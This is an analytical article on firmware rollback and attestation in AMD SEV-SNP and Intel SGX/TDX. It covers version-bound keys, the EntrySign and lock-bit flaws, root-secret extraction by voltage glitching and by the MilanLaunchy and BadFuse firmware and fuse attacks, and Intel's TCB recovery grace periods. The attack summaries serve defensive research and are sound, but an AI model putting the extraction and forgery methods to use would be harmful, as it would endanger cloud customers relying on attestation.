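A SEV-SNP report gives a verifier both the current version, which is the one running, and the committed version, which is the device's minimum. Caliptra's design also keeps these two numbers separate. According to Powell, the reported version never exceeds the committed version, and the committed version never exceeds the current one.

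The versions differ because a host can replace SNP firmware while guests are running. The new firmware is provisional until the hypervisor commits it. AMD's specification gives the example of a server that starts with release 1.51.1 and then loads 1.51.21. The hypervisor can then commit the new release or go back to 1.51.1, and the firmware rejects any other replacement, older or newer. If the new firmware detects that it can't run safely, it automatically tries to return to the committed release. Once the hypervisor commits the new release, the running firmware no longer accepts an older one.

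This table follows one Milan server whose SNP firmware moves from security version 23 to 24.

| Event | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest starts | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The host loads version 24 provisionally | 24 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| The host commits version 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| The host lowers the reported version | 24 | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| The host restarts from flash holding version 24, and a new guest starts | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

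While version 24 is provisional, the server signs with the version-23 key. If it used the version-24 key, a customer might conclude that the host could no longer return to version 23 while the guest was running. The keys that guests use for their disks are also limited to version 23. Otherwise, if a guest encrypted its disk with a version-24 key and the host then returned to version 23, nobody could open the disk.

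The specification is inconsistent about which key signs attestation reports by default during a firmware trial. According to one passage, the reported version is the current version unless the hypervisor chooses otherwise. According to the description of the configuration command, the default is the committed version. Only the committed version is consistent with Powell's rule and the specification's limit on provisional firmware.

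The host may also lower the reported version after committing, so that customers have time to download certificates for the new key. This weakens Powell's advice to judge the server by its committed version. The firmware writes the committed version into the report, so an attacker who controls flawed version-23 firmware can write 24 there and sign with the version-23 key. The result looks the same as a report from an honest host that has committed version 24 and lowered its reported version to 23. Only the reported version is tied to the key, so the customer's minimum has to apply to that one. If the reported version meets the minimum, the committed version is also useful, because the customer has reason to believe the firmware that wrote it.

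The launch version matters because a live update doesn't undo what happened before it. Suppose a guest starts on Monday under flawed firmware, an attacker uses the flaw to read its memory, and the host installs and commits the fix, version 24, on Tuesday. On Wednesday the current, committed and reported versions are all 24, but the attacker still has the data. A customer worried about such earlier attacks should reject the report because its launch version is below 24, and start the guest again.

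The host can also tell the firmware not to use the VCEK, and the report then has zeros in place of a signature. A customer can't trust anything in that report, including the versions it lists.

### How long a commitment lasts

Unlike raising a fused minimum, committing seems to last only until the next restart. According to AMD's specification, the commit command copies the current versions into the committed ones, resets the reported version, and deletes a cached signing key if the reported version changed. None of the listed steps writes to a fuse or to flash. In the specification's example, the committed release on a freshly started server is the one in flash, which the host controls. Shen and Qin assume in their threat model that an attacker can put older firmware there, and they ran outdated firmware on a Milan server in their experiments.

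The commitment also doesn't stop the boot loader from being rolled back. The committed versions include the boot loader's version, but the live-update command replaces only the SNP firmware. A new boot loader comes from flash at a restart and runs before any SNP firmware that could reject it. A separate fused minimum version could still block an old boot loader, but the commit command doesn't set one.

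This is less serious for a cloud customer than it sounds. The commitment protects a guest while it runs, and a restart destroys the encryption keys of running guests, so the host can't downgrade the firmware under a live guest by switching the server off and on. Every guest that starts afterwards has to attest again, and it is protected then because old firmware signs with a key bound to the old version.

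The hypervisor also controls when to commit firmware. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists the commit command among those the host issues. A host that never commits keeps its old firmware available, and its customers can see this from the committed version.

### A test case: the 2024–25 microcode flaw

In February 2025 AMD disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw that Google researchers found in how its processors check microcode updates. The cores are meant to accept only updates signed by AMD, but the code in ROM checked the signature improperly. An administrator on the server could therefore load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP guests. AMD's bulletin rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10.

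The fix was new microcode that blocks malicious updates. Because the faulty check is in ROM, a server that restarts with old microcode is presumably vulnerable again. The customer needs evidence that the server about to run the guest has the new microcode.

The microcode version alone is weak evidence, since the flaw lets an attacker load their own microcode onto the cores that report it. AMD also released new SNP firmware for the affected processors that support SEV-SNP. For Milan and Genoa, it listed a security version for that firmware, which the customer can check in the attestation report. The bulletin doesn't explain why, but an attacker who controls only the cores can't compute the key for a higher SNP firmware version.

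The required version depends on the processor. Milan needs SNP firmware 24, because the previous release, 23, lacks the fix. Genoa needs 23. If a customer sets a single minimum for all servers, 23 would admit unfixed Milan machines and 24 would reject fixed Genoa machines. The bulletin gives no number for Turin, though a later one lists security version 1 for the same build. Newer attestation reports include the processor's family and model, so a verifier can look up the right minimum for each machine.

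Suppose a provider offers a Milan server that still runs SNP firmware 23, and the customer requires 24. The customer's software requests a report with a fresh nonce and withholds the disk key because the reported version is 23. If the provider alters the report to read 24, the signature no longer verifies. Even a provider with complete control of the version-23 firmware can't sign with the version-24 key, so the customer's software still withholds the disk key.

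If the customer sets no minimum firmware version, the same server passes every check. The signature is valid, AMD's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to version-23 firmware on a genuine chip, the nonce is fresh, and the hash of the virtual machine's image is what the customer expected. The customer then sends the disk key to the server, even though its administrator may have replaced the microcode.

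The minimum in the guest's policy doesn't help here either, because it holds only a major and a minor release number. The unfixed Milan firmware was release 1.55.22 and the fixed one was 1.55.29, so a policy that requires 1.55 accepts both.

Even a careful customer depends on AMD to announce the flaw. AMD gave board makers the Milan fix on 13 December 2024 and published the bulletin on 3 February 2025. For just over seven weeks, customers outside the disclosure process had no reason to raise their minimum version. A customer who raised it as soon as the bulletin came out would have lost access to every server the provider had not yet updated. Customers on the first two generations, Naples and Rome, could get the microcode fix but had no version-bound key to check for it.

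### A lock that did not hold

AMD's own staff also found a flaw in the protection against downgrades. AMD (2026) reported in a February bulletin that the SEV firmware did not properly prevent changes to a lock bit, a hardware switch that, once firmware turns it on, freezes a setting. An attacker with administrator privileges could use this flaw to downgrade firmware. The flaw is CVE-2025-52536, which AMD rates 6.7. The bulletin mentions no attack that used it.

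AMD doesn't say which setting the lock protected or which component an attacker could downgrade. It rates the effect on system integrity as high and lists no effect on confidentiality. It also doesn't say whether the older firmware could still use the newer version's key, which is what matters most to a verifier. If the downgrade requires a restart, the boot ROM computes the chain again and stops at the older version. If an attacker can swap the firmware on a running server, the answer depends on whether the newer key material is still in memory when the old code takes over.

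Each fix raised the firmware's security version. The first fixed SNP firmware has version 2 on Turin, 25 on Genoa and 26 on Milan. AMD released all three in April and May 2025, about nine months before it published the flaw. A verifier that requires those versions excludes every server that still has the faulty lock, which was meant to stop servers from going back to older versions.

For Milan, the same bulletin lists two builds of the SNP firmware, 31 and 32, both with security version 26. Build 31 fixes the lock, while build 32 is the first that AMD lists as also fixing CVE-2025-0031, a memory-handling flaw that affects migrated guests. A signature with the version-26 key doesn't show which of the two builds produced it. The report includes the build number, but the key doesn't depend on it, so the number is only as reliable as the firmware that wrote it.

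### Fixes that a status bit attests

Some fixes require a further step on the server after the new code is installed, and a version number can't show that the step happened. In December 2024 AMD published *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin about CVE-2024-21944, a flaw involving memory modules that report a false size. Each module stores a record of its own capacity. If the recorded capacity is too large, two addresses can lead to the same physical memory, and an attacker may be able to overwrite a guest's data through the second address.

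AMD's remedy is a check for duplicate addresses, along with a status bit in the attestation report. Every reset sets the bit to 0, and it becomes 1 once the check finishes without finding duplicates. On Milan, the remedy needs both the platform firmware from July 2024 and SNP firmware version 23 from that October. A host could install only the SNP firmware, and its reports would then show version 23, just like those of a fully updated server. The customer would need the status bit to tell them apart.

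AMD's 2026 bulletin extends this approach by assigning numbered "mitigation bits" to several flaws. On Turin, six fixes in the bulletin belong to SNP firmware version 4, and AMD also lists a mitigation bit for three of them. For CVE-2024-21953, a flaw in the unit that controls how devices access memory, AMD tells customers to contact their operating system's vendor as well. The firmware version can't show whether the host's operating system has its part of the fix.

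The Linux kernel documentation (2026) describes how a host lists these bits, with one list for the mitigations that the firmware supports and another for those it has verified. An administrator can ask the firmware to verify a particular mitigation. The distinction between supported and verified probably matters most after a live update, when the new code is running but the old code set up the memory tables and device settings. Google's library for checking SEV-SNP reports added fields for the mitigations in force now and those in force when the guest started, according to NewReleases' *github google/go-sev-guest v0.14.0*. These two sets serve the same purpose as the current and launch versions.

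Each bit's meaning depends on the processor, so a verifier needs a table of required bits as well as a table of minimum versions. It has to check the version first because the VCEK doesn't depend on the status bits. An attacker who controls old SNP firmware can set them all to 1 and sign the report with the old key. A customer who checks the bits but sets no minimum version would accept that report.

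## The extraction of AMD's root secret in 2021 and 2026

Version-bound keys stop protecting customers once someone extracts the root secret from the chip. Researchers have done this in two ways on Milan, the first EPYC generation to use such keys. In 2021 a Berlin team extracted the secret by disturbing the processor's power supply. In 2026 Shen and Qin, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted it with software alone, starting from a flaw that AMD had mitigated in 2021.

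### The attack through the power supply

A chip computes reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages. If the voltage drops briefly, the chip may get a calculation wrong or skip an instruction. In voltage fault injection, an attacker causes such errors deliberately and may be able to make the chip skip a security check. Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues used this technique against the security processor in EPYC chips in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021).

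AMD's public key sits in flash memory, where an attacker can replace it, so the boot ROM compares the key's hash with a value fixed at the factory. Every later signature check depends on that comparison. The fault made the boot ROM accept the researchers' public key instead of AMD's, and the chip then ran firmware they had signed. The attack worked even on fully updated machines because it relied on the hardware executing AMD's code wrongly, not on a bug in the code.

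AMD's signature normally guarantees the version number in a boot loader's header. With their own key, the researchers could write any number there, and they chose 255, which gave them the top of the hash chain. They used it to compute the Milan chip's keys for every possible combination of firmware versions. They also extracted the permanent chip endorsement key from the two older generations, Naples and Rome. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the extracted keys, so that anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

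The key chain worked as AMD designed it throughout. It binds a key to the number in a header, and only AMD's signature connects that number to particular code. Once the chip accepted another signer, the number no longer identified the code.

The parts for the attack cost about 40 dollars. An attacker has to open the server and attach hardware to its circuit board, but the hardware fits inside a standard server case. The researchers prepared a Milan system in under four hours, and the attack then ran without supervision. They tested one processor from each of the three generations then on the market, all on the same model of circuit board.

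### What the stolen keys allowed

An attacker can use this method to tamper with the server that holds the victim's data. The researchers repeated the 2019 debugging attack on a Rome server by replacing AMD's latest SEV firmware with a copy that ignored the customer's policy. The customer's check would still pass, because the hash in an attestation covers the virtual machine's image but not the SEV firmware. This attack requires that the victim's server has already been altered, or that the attacker can move the victim's virtual machine to one that has.

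Key theft requires much less of an attacker, because a key from any processor of the same generation works. It made the remote attacks that the 2019 study had described for Naples possible again, and extended them to later generations.

SEV-SNP changed how migration works, so the researchers adapted the migration attack. Each customer can have a migration agent, a small separate virtual machine that decides where the customer's main machine may move. The agent can obtain the key that protects the main machine's memory in transit. An attacker can use a forged attestation report to make an agent they control look genuine, and that agent can then decrypt the memory. The researchers carried out the debugging attack, but they describe this one only as a scenario that the extracted keys make possible.

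### The dispute over physical access

Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reported AMD's reply that this was not a remote attack. AMD argued that the findings had little practical importance because an attacker would need physical access to a server. In TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, Buhren said the attacker needs physical access to some EPYC processor, but not to the one running the victim's virtual machine. A malicious administrator could buy a processor elsewhere and use its keys in the data centre. He thought this made the attack more dangerous, because nobody would have to tamper with the machines there.

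AMD's objection holds for the debugging attack but not for the key theft. Locks, cameras and guards at a data centre can stop an employee from soldering wires to a server, but they don't protect a processor that the employee bought second-hand.

Buhren said at the Black Hat security conference that only future processors could fix the problem. In March 2022 AMD declined to tell TechRadar whether its next generation would include a fix, or to comment on remote use of stolen keys. Atul Payapilly, who had proposed that providers list the keys of their own chips, became interested in the problem because his company used protected virtual machines to prove which code was running. After the 2021 result, the company could not in good faith build that service on SEV.

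AMD stated its position more formally in 2023, after researchers from the same Berlin university used voltage faults to attack the security processor in consumer chips. They targeted the firmware TPM, which stores secrets such as disk-encryption keys. AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* states that the method works only on individual units and with prolonged physical access, and that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products. An AMD spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, linked the work to the 2021 findings and said the company was developing hardware protections for future products to limit such techniques.

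The point about individual units doesn't hold for attestation, where one broken unit puts the customers of other units at risk. It does hold for laptops, since a thief who breaks one laptop's TPM learns only that laptop's secrets.

AMD has sometimes fixed problems that it considers out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, academic researchers reported another way to run their own code on the security processor, again with physical access. AMD repeated that the attack was outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but in December 2025 it released firmware with added protections for Milan and its successor, Genoa. It also listed a status bit for the fix, presumably so customers can confirm it from an attestation report.

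### Why a flaw mitigated in 2021 still works

Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the host's software and can rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware. On many servers, an administrator can rewrite that memory over the network through the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attacker, so AMD can't dismiss the attack as out of scope.

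In November 2021 AMD disclosed CVE-2021-26315, a flaw in how Milan's security processor loads firmware, but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin worked out the cause by studying the firmware. AMD distributed some Milan firmware encrypted, and its signature covered the encrypted file rather than the decrypted code. An attacker who interferes with the decryption can therefore change what the chip runs without invalidating the signature. The key that should have prevented this interference is the same in every Milan processor, so extracting it from one chip removes the protection from all of them.

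Shen and Qin call their attack MilanLaunchy. AMD's other designs avoid the mistake. In the first-generation design, the signature covers the decrypted code. In the fourth and fifth generations, the chip also compares a hash of the decrypted code with an AMD-signed value.

AMD couldn't correct the check on Milan, because the boot ROM performs it. According to Shen and Qin, AMD instead stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the boot loader's security version. But the boot ROM still accepts encrypted firmware, and Milan doesn't enforce a minimum version for its boot loader, so an attacker can reinstall a release from before the fix. Shen and Qin conclude that the flaw will remain exploitable as long as the chips are in use.

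Up to this point, the version-bound key limits the damage. The attacker changes what runs after the signature check, but the version number is in the signed header, so the boot ROM still computes keys for the old version. A customer who requires the fixed version rejects attestation reports signed with those keys. Shen and Qin accept that AMD's mitigation was effective in this respect. On Naples, the same loading flaw would have exposed a permanent key.

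Customers who don't use attestation get no such protection. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could install malicious firmware on a Milan machine before it reaches its buyer, and the machine would start normally. AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same vulnerable boot ROM and no version-bound key. Some board makers use Platform Secure Boot to restrict a processor to their own firmware, but MilanLaunchy bypasses it. The researchers advise worried owners to rewrite the flash memory with an official image.

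### Fuses that firmware could not read but could write

The loading flaw let Shen and Qin run their own code on the security processor, but the root secret should still have been out of reach. They tested the boot ROM's lock on the secret and found that it worked, since every attempt to read it returned zeros.

The lock only blocks reading. Separate hardware burns the fuses, and AMD's boot loader has a legitimate use for it, which is to record the board maker's identity for Platform Secure Boot. On an EPYC processor in its factory state, the same hardware could also burn the fuses that hold the root secret and those that determine whose firmware the chip trusts. Shen and Qin call this flaw BadFuse. They can't tell whether AMD left out write protection or built it and left it switched off.

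Write access to the fuses was enough to extract the secret in two independent ways. Milan has an undocumented set of fuses that can replace AMD's public key. An attacker who burns the hash of their own key there can sign a boot loader that the chip accepts and label it version 255, the same label the Berlin team obtained with a voltage fault. The attacker can also burn the secret's fuses one at a time and observe whether the chip's keys change. The keys change only if the fuse was not already burned, so the attacker can work out the secret's value. The chip has an error-correcting code and a checksum that could have detected such changes to the secret, but neither was active.

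With the root secret, the researchers could forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. A customer can't stop the forgeries by raising their minimum version, because the attacker can compute the key for the new version too. For that chip, the version-bound key is effectively permanent, like the key in Naples.

The software route may also weaken Payapilly's proposed list of chip keys. In 2021, an insider would have had to attach hardware to a machine in the data centre to steal a listed key. With BadFuse, an administrator with access to a listed Milan server's management controller could probably extract its key remotely.

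### AMD's reply in 2026

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 24 February, and then until 12 May because of the effect on Threadripper PRO. AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that day. It describes a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on firmware from release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. For Threadripper PRO chips, AMD recommends platform-level controls, where available, to stop unauthorised changes to flash memory.

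The bulletin doesn't mention the fuses. The researchers had reported BadFuse separately on 8 April, and they reproduce the reply they received on 29 April, in which AMD wrote that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary. AMD classed the scenario as a chain of attacks because an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

AMD is right that BadFuse needs an earlier break-in, and its statement about modern firmware is true of a server that keeps that firmware. But the owner of a SEV-SNP server may be the attacker and can reinstall the old firmware, so on Milan the first link of the chain is permanently available. MilanLaunchy alone gives an attacker keys for old versions, which a careful customer already refuses, but adding BadFuse gives them the keys for every version, so no minimum version the customer sets will help.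 AMD doesn't address this difference in the reply the researchers quote.

BadFuse might also work with another flaw in place of MilanLaunchy, if that flaw let an attacker run code on the security processor with the same access to the fuse hardware. One possible candidate is CVE-2025-61972, which AMD lists in a separate bulletin from May 2026. It is a missing lock that could let an administrator reach the chip's internal control network and potentially run code on the security processor. AMD can patch such flaws, but the owner of a machine that accepts old firmware may be able to undo the patch.

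The evidence for the fuse flaw comes from one team and one processor model, the EPYC 7413, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. In its reply, AMD disputed the need for action but not the extraction itself, which gives the result more weight. AMD doesn't appear to have revised that reply since May. The table lists what each team established for each generation.

| EPYC generation | Voltage fault, Buhren and colleagues | Loading flaw, Shen and Qin | Writable fuses, Shen and Qin |
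|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (first) | Extracted the permanent key | Design not vulnerable | Not tested |
| Rome (second) | Extracted the permanent key | Not assessed separately | Not tested |
| Milan (third) | Extracted keys for all versions | Ran their own code | Extracted the root secret |
| Genoa and Turin (fourth and fifth) | Not yet on sale | Design not vulnerable | Not tested |

The blanks in the last column matter most to anyone buying newer machines. Genoa and Turin check decrypted firmware correctly, which prevents MilanLaunchy, but their fuses may still lack write protection. Customers who want to rely on those generations need AMD or another research team to determine whether the fuses are protected.

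Other attacks from 2026 produce false attestations without extracting the root secret. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later one. Both interfere with how the chip routes memory traffic during startup. If AMD fixes such a flaw in firmware and raises the security version, customers can lock out vulnerable machines by requiring the new version. This defense fails once an attacker has the root secret. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from Intel machines.

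### Proposed repairs and their costs

The Berlin researchers suggest countering voltage faults with circuits, common in smartcards, that monitor the supply voltage and shut the chip down when the voltage is abnormal. A fault with an unexpected shape might still get past them. Authenticating the messages between the processor and its voltage regulator would not be enough, because an attacker with access to the board could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would not be enough either, because electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without contact. The boot ROM could repeat its most important checks so that a single error isn't enough to defeat them, but this takes extra time, and nobody has a complete model of what faults can do to a chip.

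Both teams also discuss changing what goes into the key. In the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry design for deriving device keys, the chip mixes in a hash of the firmware. An attacker's own boot loader, labelled 255, would have a different hash from any AMD release, so the keys derived from it would match none of AMD's certificates.

The drawback is that every change to the firmware changes the key, even one unrelated to security. Milan's SNP firmware builds 31 and 32, which now share a key, would each have their own, and AMD would have to certify both. A guest that had encrypted its disk under build 31 would need another way to open it under build 32. Buhren and colleagues say they can't fully judge whether AMD could accept this because they don't know its requirements.

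Hashing the firmware wouldn't help if the root secret leaks directly from the fuses, because someone who has the secret can download AMD's genuine release, compute its hash and derive the key. To prevent such leaks, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the fuses that hold the secret. They also suggest turning on the error-correcting code and checksum, which would limit how many bits an attacker could change before the chip refused to start. Such a code suits a secret that should never change after it leaves the factory, though it doesn't work for a fuse counter.

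They would also remove the option to replace AMD's public key, or mix the public key into the derivation so that a chip with a different trusted signer would compute different secrets. Either change requires a new boot ROM, so neither can help Milan. Write protection for the fuses might still be possible on chips already in servers if AMD built it in but left it off. AMD would have to be able to switch it on permanently, because otherwise an attacker could remove the protection by reinstalling the old firmware.

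## Intel SGX and TDX, where the verifier sets the minimum

An AMD customer has to read AMD's security bulletins to work out which firmware versions to refuse. Intel publishes this information as signed data that a verifier's software can apply automatically. Each verifier chooses how soon a newly disclosed flaw counts against a machine, and Intel's default gives the machine's owner a year to install the fix.

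Intel has two technologies that protect programs from the server's owner. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects enclaves, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects whole virtual machines, much as AMD's SEV-SNP does. SGX and TDX rely on the same certificates for attestation.

### A key and a certificate for each version

Intel's trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for a protected program to stay safe, including the processor, its microcode and a few enclaves that Intel writes itself. Each part that Intel can update has a security version number. According to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, a processor refuses to load microcode with a lower number than the microcode it is running. That check doesn't determine what the processor runs after a restart, when the owner's BIOS (the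 board's startup firmware) can supply the microcode, so a remote verifier needs separate evidence of what is running.

The evidence is a version-bound key, Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. The processor derives it from a secret in the chip and the current versions of its microcode and other components. Intel's enclaves can obtain keys for the current and older versions but not for newer ones, the same effect AMD achieves with its hash chain. A microcode update that raises the security version gives the machine new attestation keys and new keys for the data that enclaves store, as *AGAPECert* (2022) notes in its security analysis of an SGX-based certification system.

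Intel has the chip's provisioning secrets, so it can compute the public half of each key. It issues a separate certificate for each version level, which lists sixteen component versions and the version of the provisioning certification enclave, the Intel program that uses the key. If an owner reinstalls old microcode, the machine signs with an older key, and the matching certificate lists the old versions.

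The arrangement requires Intel to handle very sensitive secrets. The owner of a server with several processors can let Intel store the platform's root keys or have Intel discard them after computing a certificate. Storing them makes later certificates easier to issue, but anyone who broke into the store could derive keys for many servers.

TDX adds the TDX module, software that manages the protected virtual machines. The module's version appears in the attestation itself, not in the certificate. The verifier presumably has to rely on the processor and the module's loader to record that version correctly, but the certificate covers the versions of both.

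### TCB recovery

After Intel fixes a flaw in the trusted computing base (TCB), it starts a process called TCB recovery. It releases the new components, issues certificates for the new version levels, and publishes new reference data, a signed list of each processor model's version levels and their statuses. Unpatched machines keep working, but the new data places them at a lower level.

The verifier goes through the levels in order, starting with the newest, and stops at the first one where every number on the machine's certificate is at least as high as the number listed. In a sample published by Intel, two levels require the same component versions but different versions of the provisioning certification enclave. The newer level requires version 11 and has the status "up to date", while the older one requires version 5 and has the status "out of date". A machine with version 8 matches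 only the older level, so its status is "out of date". A machine with version 4 matches neither, and Intel treats it as unsupported.

A machine that already has a fix may still report that it lacks it. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, new microcode can take effect as soon as the operating system loads it, but for some flaws the attestation changes only once the owner has installed a BIOS that contains the microcode. For other flaws the owner can update a running server, but has to shut down every enclave, update the recorded version and restart the enclaves.

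Intel sometimes corrects the reference data too. For its nineteenth recovery, Intel revised the requirements for several processors so that an update loaded by the operating system was enough. Verifiers that had cached the earlier data had to refresh it.

### What each status means and who acts on it

The reference data assigns one of seven status values to each level.

| Status | Meaning, according to Intel |
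|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the fixes that the reference data requires |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Up to date, but the enclave's own code may need extra protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Up to date, but the owner may need to change a setting |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Up to date, but both of these may be necessary |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a required fix |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks a required fix and may also need a different setting |
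| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy |

The settings are often ordinary. Intel assigns "configuration needed" for some flaws if the owner has left on hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core, and for others because of integrated graphics or an unlocked voltage control. None of these cases involves a downgrade, since the machine may have the newest firmware.

Software hardening is harder to check because Intel's reference data doesn't show whether an enclave includes it. The verifier has to recognise the enclave by its hash and know whether the developer included the hardening in that build.

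Once a processor model reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for flaws. From the next recovery onwards, Intel does not give that model a positive status, even if its owner has installed every available update.

Intel supplies the status, but the verifier decides whether to accept the machine. Intel gives the example of a verifier that accepts an outdated machine because the missing fixes concern only very minor flaws. A bank could require the status "up to date", while a video service could accept the same server with any status except "revoked".

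Verifiers also need to check the security version of stored attestations. *AGAPECert* lets owners of private data produce certificates about that data inside an enclave, and a regulator may read those certificates much later. An owner could use a known flaw to steal the attestation key from their own machine and forge a certificate. *AGAPECert* therefore records the security version in each certificate, so that the regulator can judge it by the flaws known at the time of reading. After a serious failure of SGX, owners may need to update their machines and produce the certificates again.

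### One recovery from disclosure to enforcement

A verifier can ask Intel for "early" reference data, which Intel usually publishes on the day it discloses a flaw, or for "standard" data, which usually follows twelve months later. Intel returns the standard data by default.

Intel's twentieth recovery shows the difference. Intel disclosed the flaws on 12 August 2025, and the standard data began to require the fixes on 12 August 2026. Servers with fourth-generation Xeon processors needed microcode delivered in a new BIOS, plus a new TDX module. The table applies Intel's actual dates to a hypothetical server whose owner installs the fixes, then goes back to the old BIOS on a board that allows it.

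| Date | Event | Verifier using standard data | Verifier using early data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Intel discloses the flaws and publishes early data for recovery 20 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 1 October 2025 | The owner installs the new BIOS and TDX module | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| 10 February 2026 | Intel publishes early data for recovery 21, and the owner installs its TDX module the same day | UpToDate | UpToDate |
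| 1 March 2026 | The owner restores the old BIOS | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 13 May 2026 | Standard data moves to recovery 19, which doesn't affect this processor | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 12 August 2026 | Standard data moves to recovery 20 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

The verifier with standard data accepts the downgraded server as up to date from 1 March to 12 August 2026, more than five months. If the owner had never installed the fixes, the verifier would have accepted the server for a full year, with the flaws public throughout. The version-bound key works properly the whole time. The certificate lists the old microcode, but the verifier's rule still allows it.

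Recovery 21 concerns only TDX, and its grace period lasts until 10 February 2027. As of October 2026, a verifier that uses the standard data still accepts a TDX module without that recovery's fixes.

Intel says it delays enforcement because enforcing immediately could cut off many users whose machines have no update yet, and because cloud providers need time to patch all their servers. Under an earlier policy, Intel made new reference data available about six to eight weeks after disclosure. According to Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, the gap grew to six months with the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months with the November 2024 recovery.

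Faulty updates can delay enforcement further. Intel planned to enforce a set of fixes in its production service from 19 July 2022, but postponed this because some products had problems with the updates. Its new goal was to start no later than 18 April 2023. The microcode already protected the machines that had installed it, but a verifier couldn't identify those machines from the status.

### Replaying the reference data

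As with firmware, a valid signature on the reference data doesn't show that it is the latest. A cloud provider with unpatched servers could give its customers older data, under which those servers still count as up to date. Intel requires production systems to use a cache instead of requesting the data from Intel for each attestation, and the provider may run that cache.

Each list includes its issue date and the date by which Intel will issue the next one, which are thirty days apart in Intel's samples. A verifier that rejects expired lists and has a clock the provider can't change won't accept a two-year-old copy. In the example above, it could still accept the downgraded server until about 10 September 2026 if its copy of the old list dated from just before the changeover.

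Expiry dates don't help during the grace period, because Intel keeps issuing the older rules with new dates. On 1 March 2026, a provider could obtain two fresh lists with valid Intel signatures, one that accepted the old BIOS and one that rejected it. Beekman writes that a verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate couldn't tell them apart. This wasn't a big problem when the lists were at most six weeks apart, but with a twelve-month gap a provider could postpone updates for a year without the customer noticing.

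Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. Intel responded in April 2025 by publishing a signed index of its evaluation numbers. The evaluation number rises with each recovery, and every list includes its number. This in effect lets a verifier set a minimum version for the reference data. If it requires at least number 20, it rejects a list numbered 19, however recently that list was issued.

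A verifier can also use the numbers to choose a rule between the early and standard ones. Scott_R_Intel describes a customer whose servers have the fixes from one recovery when Intel publishes another. These servers would fail under the early data, and the standard data would reflect neither recovery, so the customer requests the list for the number in between. Intel no longer serves lists older than the standard one.

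The index is signed data with an issue date, so a provider that controls the customer's connection could still withhold a new index and replay last month's. Intel warns that it can add a number at any time, so an index may become outdated before its next-update date. A verifier can reduce this risk by fetching the index from Intel over its own connection or by taking the minimum number from Intel's public announcements.

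### SGX.Fail

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, examined whether TCB recovery protected real products. They surveyed how quickly six motherboard makers published BIOS updates for six well-known SGX flaws. About 52 days after publication of a flaw, the makers had updates for half of their product lines.

That is roughly as long as Intel's old grace period, so a verifier that enforced fixes after six to eight weeks would have rejected many machines whose owners had no update to install. This doesn't show that a year is necessary. The survey measured when makers posted updates on their websites, not when owners installed them. The researchers suspect that many machines never get the update, since installation is often manual, but they could not measure this remotely. A cloud company with its own engineers should be able to update faster than the owner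 of a home computer, but Intel's default gives both a year.

The team also attacked two products that relied on SGX. They chose these as case studies, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

The Secret Network is a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep the contents of its transactions private. Its market value was about 150 million dollars in October 2022. All its enclaves derived their decryption keys from one shared 32-byte secret. Researchers joined the network with a server whose processor had known flaws that Intel had not yet addressed through TCB recovery. They extracted the shared secret, which they could have used to decrypt the internal state of every contract on the network, but they tested this only on their own transactions.

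The network's operators could not have relied on Intel's status to keep the server out, because Intel was not yet enforcing the fixes, probably partly due to the 2022 postponement. The design also let one bad machine do lasting damage. Raising the minimum version later would keep that server out, but it wouldn't make the shared secret private again, and anyone with an old copy of the blockchain could still use it to decrypt the data.

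The other product was PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date. The researchers could extract attestation keys from such machines with an already public attack, which helped them work out how the copy protection operated. They then extracted disc decryption keys from PowerDVD's enclaves and outlined how to remove a film's encryption completely.

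PowerDVD's vendor knew from the attestation that these machines were outdated and let them play discs anyway. The researchers see this as a choice forced by the market, because such vendors lose many customers if they insist on patched machines and lose the protection if they don't. A film player uses attestation to guard against its own customers, so accepting their outdated machines defeats most of the purpose of attestation. In a later presentation, van Schaik and colleagues advised developers to assume that SGX will break again and to plan their recovery in advance.

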